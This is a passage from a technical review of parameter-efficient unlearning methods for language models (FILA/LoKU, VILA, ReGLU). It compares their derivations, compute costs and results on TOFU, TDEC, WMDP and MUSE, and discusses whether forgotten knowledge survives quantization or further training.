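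The experiments give the correction some support. On the small model Phi-1.5B, it improved forgetting scores on TOFU on average with each of the three losses that Kim and colleagues tried. When they drew the forget set at random, so that its mean gradient should be close to that of the full data, the corrected and uncorrected importance scores worked about equally well, as they should if the argument for the correction is right. But they also tested importance scores based on the average gradient or its average absolute size. With IHL, these did worse than VILA on Phi-1.5B and slightly better on Llama-2-7B, so VILA's advantage over FILA may not depend on measuring variance.

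Their other objection is that FILA needs gradients for all the model's weights, although the point of LoRA is to avoid working with so many. VILA attaches temporary adapters and records gradients only for $A$ and $B$. Both matrices start with small random numbers, because neither would receive a gradient if both were zero. VILA then estimates the variance for each full weight from those of the adapter entries:

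$$\mathrm{Var}_D[\Delta W_{ij}] \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r}\mathrm{Var}_D[\Delta B_{ik}]\,\mathrm{Var}_D[\Delta A_{kj}].$$

This reduces the storage for the scores on Llama-2-7B from about 25 GB, roughly twice the size of the model, to 0.3 GB.

The derivation of this formula assumes that the average gradients of $A$ and $B$ are negligible, even though VILA's correction exists because average gradients can be large. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not strictly accurate, and in practice they compute the variance of each adapter entry exactly.

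They also assume that the product of the two updates, $\Delta B\,\Delta A$, is far larger than the mixed terms, which involve the starting matrices. In their measurements on the forget set, the product has an average norm of 688,128, against about 40 for each mixed term. But these figures use raw gradients as the updates. After one step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001, the product would shrink to about 0.007 and the mixed terms to about 0.004, so neither would clearly dominate.

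The results therefore support the shortcut more than the proof does. On Phi-1.5B, using the shortcut without the variance correction changed FILA's average forgetting scores only slightly. But it adds a setting to tune, the standard deviation of the initial random numbers. Training failed for two of the three losses at 0.01 and for all three at 0.40.

### ReGLU and directions in the outputs

FILA and VILA both depend on distinguishing the weights that matter for the forget set from those that matter for other text. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of such localized unlearning uncertain because researchers have not evaluated it thoroughly enough.

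It may fail because of superposition, the tendency of neural networks to use the same weights for many concepts. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* that this is why methods based on the importance of single weights still damage retained knowledge. Their alternative, ReGLU, searches for directions in a layer's outputs that are active on the forget set and largely inactive on the retain set.

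For example, suppose a layer has two outputs, and forget passages produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1) while retain passages produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Each output is 1 or −1 equally often in both sets, so measuring either one alone can't distinguish them. But the dot product of the outputs with the direction (1, 1) is 2 or −2 for forget passages and 0 for retain passages, which separates the two sets completely.

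To find such directions, ReGLU runs a sample of each set through the model and records the layer's outputs $h = Wx$. It averages the matrices $hh^T$ over each set and takes a weighted difference:

$$C_\Delta = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[hh^T] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[hh^T].$$

The setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the retain set gets. In the example, with $\beta = 0.5$,

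$$C_\Delta = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} - \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue points along (1, 1). ReGLU puts the top $r$ eigenvectors in a matrix $Q$, sets $B = Q$ and $A = Q^TW$, and freezes $W - BA$. As with FILA, the model's outputs are unchanged at the start. The adapter in the example carries the whole output for the forget passages and none of it for the retain passages.

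Xiao and colleagues adapt a theorem by Luo and colleagues to show that this choice maximizes the weighted difference between the adapter's average squared output on the forget set and on the retain set. The proof compares only adapters that project the layer's original output onto $r$ directions. Without this restriction there would be no maximum, because doubling the adapter would quadruple any positive difference.

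ReGLU also constrains the adapter during training, which FILA and VILA do not. It finds the main directions of the retain set's outputs, 128 of them in the experiments, and penalizes the columns of $B$ for pointing along them. On a scale where 1 means the adapter avoids these directions completely, ReGLU scored 0.87 on Llama-2-7B, VILA 0.82 and FILA 0.70. Without the penalty, ReGLU scored 0.82, the same as VILA, so its lead on this measure came from the penalty and not from choosing directions instead of weights.

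### What the preparation costs

Two groups timed the methods on Llama-2-7B with the three TOFU tasks. Kim and colleagues included the unlearning run in their times, while Xiao and colleagues timed only the preparation. The groups also used different GPUs, so the hours are comparable only within each group.

| Method | Measured by | 1% of authors (GPU hours) | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILA | Kim and colleagues | 0.27 | 1.27 | 9.22 |
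| VILA | Kim and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Retraining | Kim and colleagues | 2.28 | 2.18 | 2.08 |
| FILA | Xiao and colleagues | 0.71 | 3.13 | 23.32 |
| VILA | Xiao and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| ReGLU | Xiao and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| ReGLU with approximate decomposition | Xiao and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On the 10% task, FILA took more than four times as long as retraining without the forgotten authors. Scoring the weights took 9.10 hours, and the unlearning itself took 0.12 hours. Retraining on TOFU only repeats the fine-tuning, but for text that a model learned in pretraining, FILA would still take far less time than repeating the pretraining.

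Kim and colleagues claim a speedup of up to 40 times over FILA, but their figures for the whole run on the 10% task give about 26 times. The larger number fits the scoring step alone, if VILA's unlearning run also takes about 0.12 hours.

FILA's computing time also rises more steeply than its formula implies. Doubling the forget set from 5% to 10% of the authors should at most roughly double the number of gradients, yet the time rose more than sevenfold in both groups' tests. The implementation is probably the cause, so a better one might narrow the gap. A developer could also estimate the Fisher information from a sample of the data, as ReGLU does with outputs.

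ReGLU computes no gradients during preparation. It only runs text forward through the model and then finds eigenvectors. Finding the eigenvectors takes most of the time, and takes about as long for a large forget set as for a small one. An approximate method that computes only the leading eigenvectors eliminates most of that time. With it, Xiao and colleagues prepared the adapters for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in at most 0.29 GPU hours.

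## Training, stopping and judging the result

After FILA has set the starting values, LoKU trains the adapters on two losses at once. It applies IHL to the forget set and the ordinary next-token loss to the retain set:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \sum_{x_f \in D_f,\ x_r \in D_r} \big[L_{\text{IHL}}(x_f) + L(x_r)\big].$$

Cha and colleagues print this formula with the two sets swapped. Taken literally, it would make the model unlearn the retain set and train it on the text it should forget, but the rest of the paper makes the intended meaning clear.

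The two losses have equal weight in the formula, but their gradients differ in size. IHL's gradient on a true token's logit never exceeds 0.5. The retain loss raises a true token's logit with a gradient of size $1 - p(x)$, which approaches 1 as the token's probability falls toward 0. A badly damaged retain token therefore gets a larger gradient than any forget token. Under GD the two gradients can be equally large, because the gradient ascent term also approaches 1. The retain loss has little effect while the model still predicts the retain set well, so it mostly repairs damage that has already occurred.

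### Settings

| | TDEC | TOFU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-Neo 125M, 1.3B and 2.7B | Phi-1.5B and Llama2-7B |
| Adapter ranks | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0002 (Phi), 0.0001 (Llama) |
| Training length | until forgotten, at most 20 epochs | 5 epochs |

An epoch is one pass over the forget set. On TOFU, each update uses 32 questions, so five epochs give a little over 60 updates on the 10% task but at most 10 on the 1% task. Having so few updates may be why most methods barely change the model on the 1% task at low ranks.

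The developer also has to choose which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues had good results on ordinary tasks with adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Cha and colleagues found that with only these adapters, GPT-Neo 125M did not forget the TDEC passages within 20 epochs, even at rank 32. Adapters on the feed-forward layers succeeded much more often, so the main TDEC experiments use both sets. Size may explain some of the difference, because GPT-Neo's feed-forward matrices are larger and, at the same rank, their adapters have two and a half times as many trainable weights as those on the query and value matrices.

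### TDEC: stopping at the level of unseen text

After each epoch on TDEC, the experimenters measure extraction likelihood (EL) and memorization accuracy (MA) on the forget set, and they stop once both have reached the thresholds for unseen text. They count a run as failed if this takes more than 20 epochs. The methods therefore train for different numbers of epochs, and the comparison shows how much each one damages the model in reaching the same thresholds.

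The table gives perplexity on the Pile (lower is better). The LoRA columns use rank 16, so the number of trained weights is 0.7% to 1.6% of the number in the full model.

| GPT-Neo | Before | GA, all weights | GD, all weights | IHL, all weights | GD, LoRA | IHL, LoRA | GD+FILA | LoKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 17.8 | 577.8 | 54.2 | 18.1 | 129.4 | 32.9 | 89.5 | 24.0 |
| 1.3B | 11.5 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 31.8 | 14.9 | 54.5 | 14.7 |
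| 2.7B | 10.4 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 10.7 | 61.1 | 22.2 | 68.7 | 16.0 |

The largest gap, a perplexity of 577.8 for GA against 18.1 for IHL, overstates IHL's advantage, because the IHL runs also train on the retain set and the GA runs do not. GD is the fairer comparison. IHL is still clearly better than GD on the smallest model, with a perplexity of 18.1 against 54.2. On the 1.3B model, GD with all weights trained has slightly better perplexity than IHL and equal scores on the reasoning tests. On the 2.7B model, IHL has much better perplexity, but the two again tie on reasoning.

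The case for IHL is stronger with LoRA, where it beats GD at every size. LoKU, which adds FILA to IHL, improves the results further and needs fewer epochs than IHL with ordinary adapters, 6.0 instead of 11.4 on the smallest model and 10.3 instead of 17.8 on the largest. On the 1.3B model, the two methods have nearly equal perplexity, but the IHL runs used all 20 epochs and ended with an average MA of 44.6%, compared with 29.6% for LoKU. The threshold is about 33%, so many of the IHL models had evidently not forgotten their passages.

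FILA does not help every loss. With GD on the 1.3B model, it cut the number of epochs from 19.3 to 7.8 but raised perplexity from 31.8 to 54.5. Cha and colleagues conclude that FILA accelerates whatever effect the loss already has, including the divergence caused by gradient ascent.

The paper also describes LoKU as competitive with training all the weights. That is true compared with GD on the smallest model, but IHL with all weights trained has lower perplexity than LoKU at every size. On the 2.7B model, LoKU lowers reasoning accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, while IHL with all weights trained lowers it by 0.5. FILA reduces the harm from using a low rank but does not remove it.

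One weakness of the stopping rule is that it sets a maximum EL but no minimum. On the 1.3B model, LoKU finishes with an EL of 0.5%, far below the threshold of 5.68%, so the model reproduces the forgotten passages less than it would reproduce text it was never trained on. TOFU can detect this excessive forgetting because it has a reference model.

### TOFU: a narrow target

LoKU's best TOFU result on Llama2-7B is on the 10% task at rank 4. The last column is the length-adjusted probability that the model gives the forgotten answers.

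| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| GA | 0.0023 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GD | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| NPO | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| IHL | $4 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| LoKU | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Reference model | 1 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

GD and IHL keep their utility here largely because they forget almost nothing. GA and NPO forget much more but lose a good part of their utility. Only LoKU passes the forget quality test, and it loses no utility.

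Raising the rank might be expected to help, since it gives the adapter more freedom. On this task it makes forget quality collapse:

| LoKU on Llama2-7B, 10% task | Forget quality | Truth ratio | Overlap with forgotten answers (ROUGE-L) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 4 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Rank 8 | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Rank 16 | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
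| Rank 32 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Reference model | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The models at ranks 8 to 32 have forgotten too much. Answers from a model that never saw these authors still have a wording overlap of 0.40 with the correct answers, presumably because the questions reveal some of the wording. At rank 16 the overlap is only 0.04, and the truth ratio has overshot the reference. Someone who compared the two models could tell that the rank-16 model had once learned about these authors. Cha and colleagues liken this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Model utility stays between 0.63 and 0.65 throughout, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

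IHL with ordinary adapters also reaches a truth ratio of 0.79 at rank 32, with a forget quality of $1 \times 10^{-8}$, so FILA is not the sole cause. This fits the loss, which keeps falling as the replacement token's probability rises, even long after that token has overtaken the true one. With FILA, the model reaches that stage sooner.

At ranks 8 and 16, forget quality came close to its maximum partway through training and then fell. Stopping earlier would have given an excellent result, but the experimenters could identify the right moment only because they had a reference model. A developer removing real text has no such model, and Cha and colleagues leave the question of when to stop to future work. Adding a lower limit to the TDEC rule's existing upper limit could partly solve this, because training would then stop near the scores for unseen text rather than anywhere below them.

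In the full results, LoKU's forget quality exceeds the 0.05 threshold in only two of the 24 settings (two models, three forget sets and four ranks). These are the rank-4 result above and Phi-1.5B on the 10% task at rank 16, which reaches 0.12. On the 1% task, which the paper calls fairly straightforward, LoKU's forget quality stays below the threshold, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.03.

Other methods passed three times, each time with a large loss of model utility. GD with FILA scored 0.24 on Phi-1.5B and 0.33 on Llama2-7B, both on the 1% task at rank 16, with a model utility of zero. GA scored 0.11 once on Llama2-7B, after utility had dropped from 0.63 to 0.34. LoKU's real advantage on TOFU is thus that it keeps utility while moving toward the reference model, though it seldom reaches it at the end of a fixed five epochs.

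### Later tests by other groups

Two later groups tested how well each method can perform with better tuning. They tried several settings, discarded every model that had lost more than 5% of its original utility, and reported the best forget quality among the rest. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of forget quality for Llama2-7B, so a score above −1.3 is a pass.

| Method | Measured by | 1% of authors | 5% | 10% |
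|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHL | Xiao and colleagues | −2.9 | −14.3 | −16.6 |
| LoKU | Xiao and colleagues | −2.2 | −11.2 | −7.5 |
| IHL+VILA | Xiao and colleagues | −2.5 | −8.2 | −11.1 |
| IHL+ReGLU | Xiao and colleagues | −0.7 | −5.4 | −1.1 |
| IHL | Kim and colleagues | −3.30 | −12.53 | −7.70 |
| LoKU | Kim and colleagues | −3.30 | −0.95 | −0.47 |
| IHL+VILA | Kim and colleagues | −1.27 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

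Both groups found that FILA helps IHL on TOFU. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the average over the three tasks rises from −11.3 for IHL to −6.9 for LoKU, which combines IHL with FILA, and to −2.4 for their own method, ReGLU. But the groups disagree sharply about how well LoKU works. On the 5% task, Kim and colleagues report a p-value of 0.11, a clear pass, while Xiao and colleagues report a p-value about ten orders of magnitude smaller.

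Differences in how the papers searched for settings may explain much of the gap. Kim and colleagues gave every method 15 random trials at rank 8, varied the weight of the retain loss, and evaluated the model after each epoch. Xiao and colleagues used rank 32 and fixed that weight at 1. For Llama2-7B, they list three learning rates, plus two values for each of two settings that only ReGLU has, which gives 12 combinations for ReGLU but only three for LoKU. ReGLU's lead may therefore come partly from its larger search.

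In both studies, the experimenters also picked the winning model by its forget quality, which requires a reference model to measure. The scores therefore show what a method can reach when a reference model is available, and a developer without one should expect worse results.

TOFU tests knowledge from a recent round of fine-tuning. To test knowledge from pretraining, both groups used WMDP, a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, on which random guessing scores 25%. FILA did not help IHL on WMDP. Xiao and colleagues started from a model that answered 54.6% of the questions correctly. IHL with ordinary adapters lowered this to 47.2%, IHL with FILA (LoKU) to 48.8%, and IHL with ReGLU to 41.4%. Kim and colleagues measured 50% both with and without FILA.

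IHL was not the best loss on WMDP either. With ReGLU, GD lowered accuracy to 35.1% and IHL to 41.4%. With VILA, GD lowered it to 38.1% and IHL to 51.0%. All these models kept at least 95% of their score on a general knowledge test. Kim and colleagues also found GD ahead of IHL with VILA, at 40% against 45%. The instability of gradient ascent evidently matters less when the adapters are well initialized and the experimenter discards damaged models.

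Long copyrighted text was even harder to unlearn. Kim and colleagues used MUSE Books, a benchmark built on the Harry Potter novels, and limited training to two epochs. The original model scored 85.5 for word-for-word overlap with the books. LoKU only reduced this to 85.4, while IHL with VILA reduced it to 14.2. The forget set has about 1.1 million tokens, whereas a TDEC forget set has 32 short passages totalling 6,400 tokens, so success on TDEC is weak evidence that a method can unlearn whole books.

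Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared LoKU with LUNE, a simpler LoRA method that trains the adapters on statements contradicting the facts to be forgotten. On TOFU, Mistral-7B trained with LoKU stopped giving the forgotten answer to 85.0% of prompts and kept 92.4% of its general performance. The corresponding figures were 89.0% and 94.4% for LUNE, and 69.5% and 87.2% for GA. LoKU came second to LUNE in general performance on all four benchmarks in the study. The forgetting scores count any acceptable output without the forgotten fact as a success, including the kind of confident falsehood that LUNE trains the model to produce. They don't measure whether the model resembles one that never learned the fact.

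The same study offers some evidence on how firmly LoKU removes knowledge. The LoKU models output the forgotten information in 12% to 16% of cases with the original prompts, and in 20% to 25% when Liu and colleagues rephrased them.

### Does the forgetting last?

Besides rephrasing prompts, users of an open model can change its weights, sometimes without trying to recover what was unlearned. One common change is quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, rounding moves it back to 0.50. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which low-bit quantization revived supposedly forgotten knowledge.

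For LoRA, the risk that quantization undoes unlearning should depend on how the developer stores the result. Quantizing the frozen weights cannot round away what the adapter learned if the adapter stays separate and at full precision. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights first, quantization can erase small changes, as it can in any other model.

Further training is the more serious threat. Xu and colleagues unlearned text from the model Yi-6B with six methods, including GA, NPO and training on random labels. With one variant of GA, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass over the forget set then brought it back to about 77%. Such a pass would teach the text to any model, so this is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived. Training on retained or unrelated text also restored accuracy on the forget set,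 though more slowly, which is stronger evidence.

Even when a model's performance collapses completely, the knowledge may remain. After repeated unlearning requests, some models lost their performance on both the forget and retain sets, but brief training restored it. Quantization, adversarial prompts and worked examples in the prompt did not restore it, so anyone testing with only these methods would have wrongly concluded that the text was erased. Xu and colleagues found only one case of apparently permanent forgetting that left other abilities intact.

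LoKU probably shares the weakness that Yin and colleagues found in 14 other methods, because neither term of its objective makes the forgotten text harder to relearn. Their experiments did not include LoKU.
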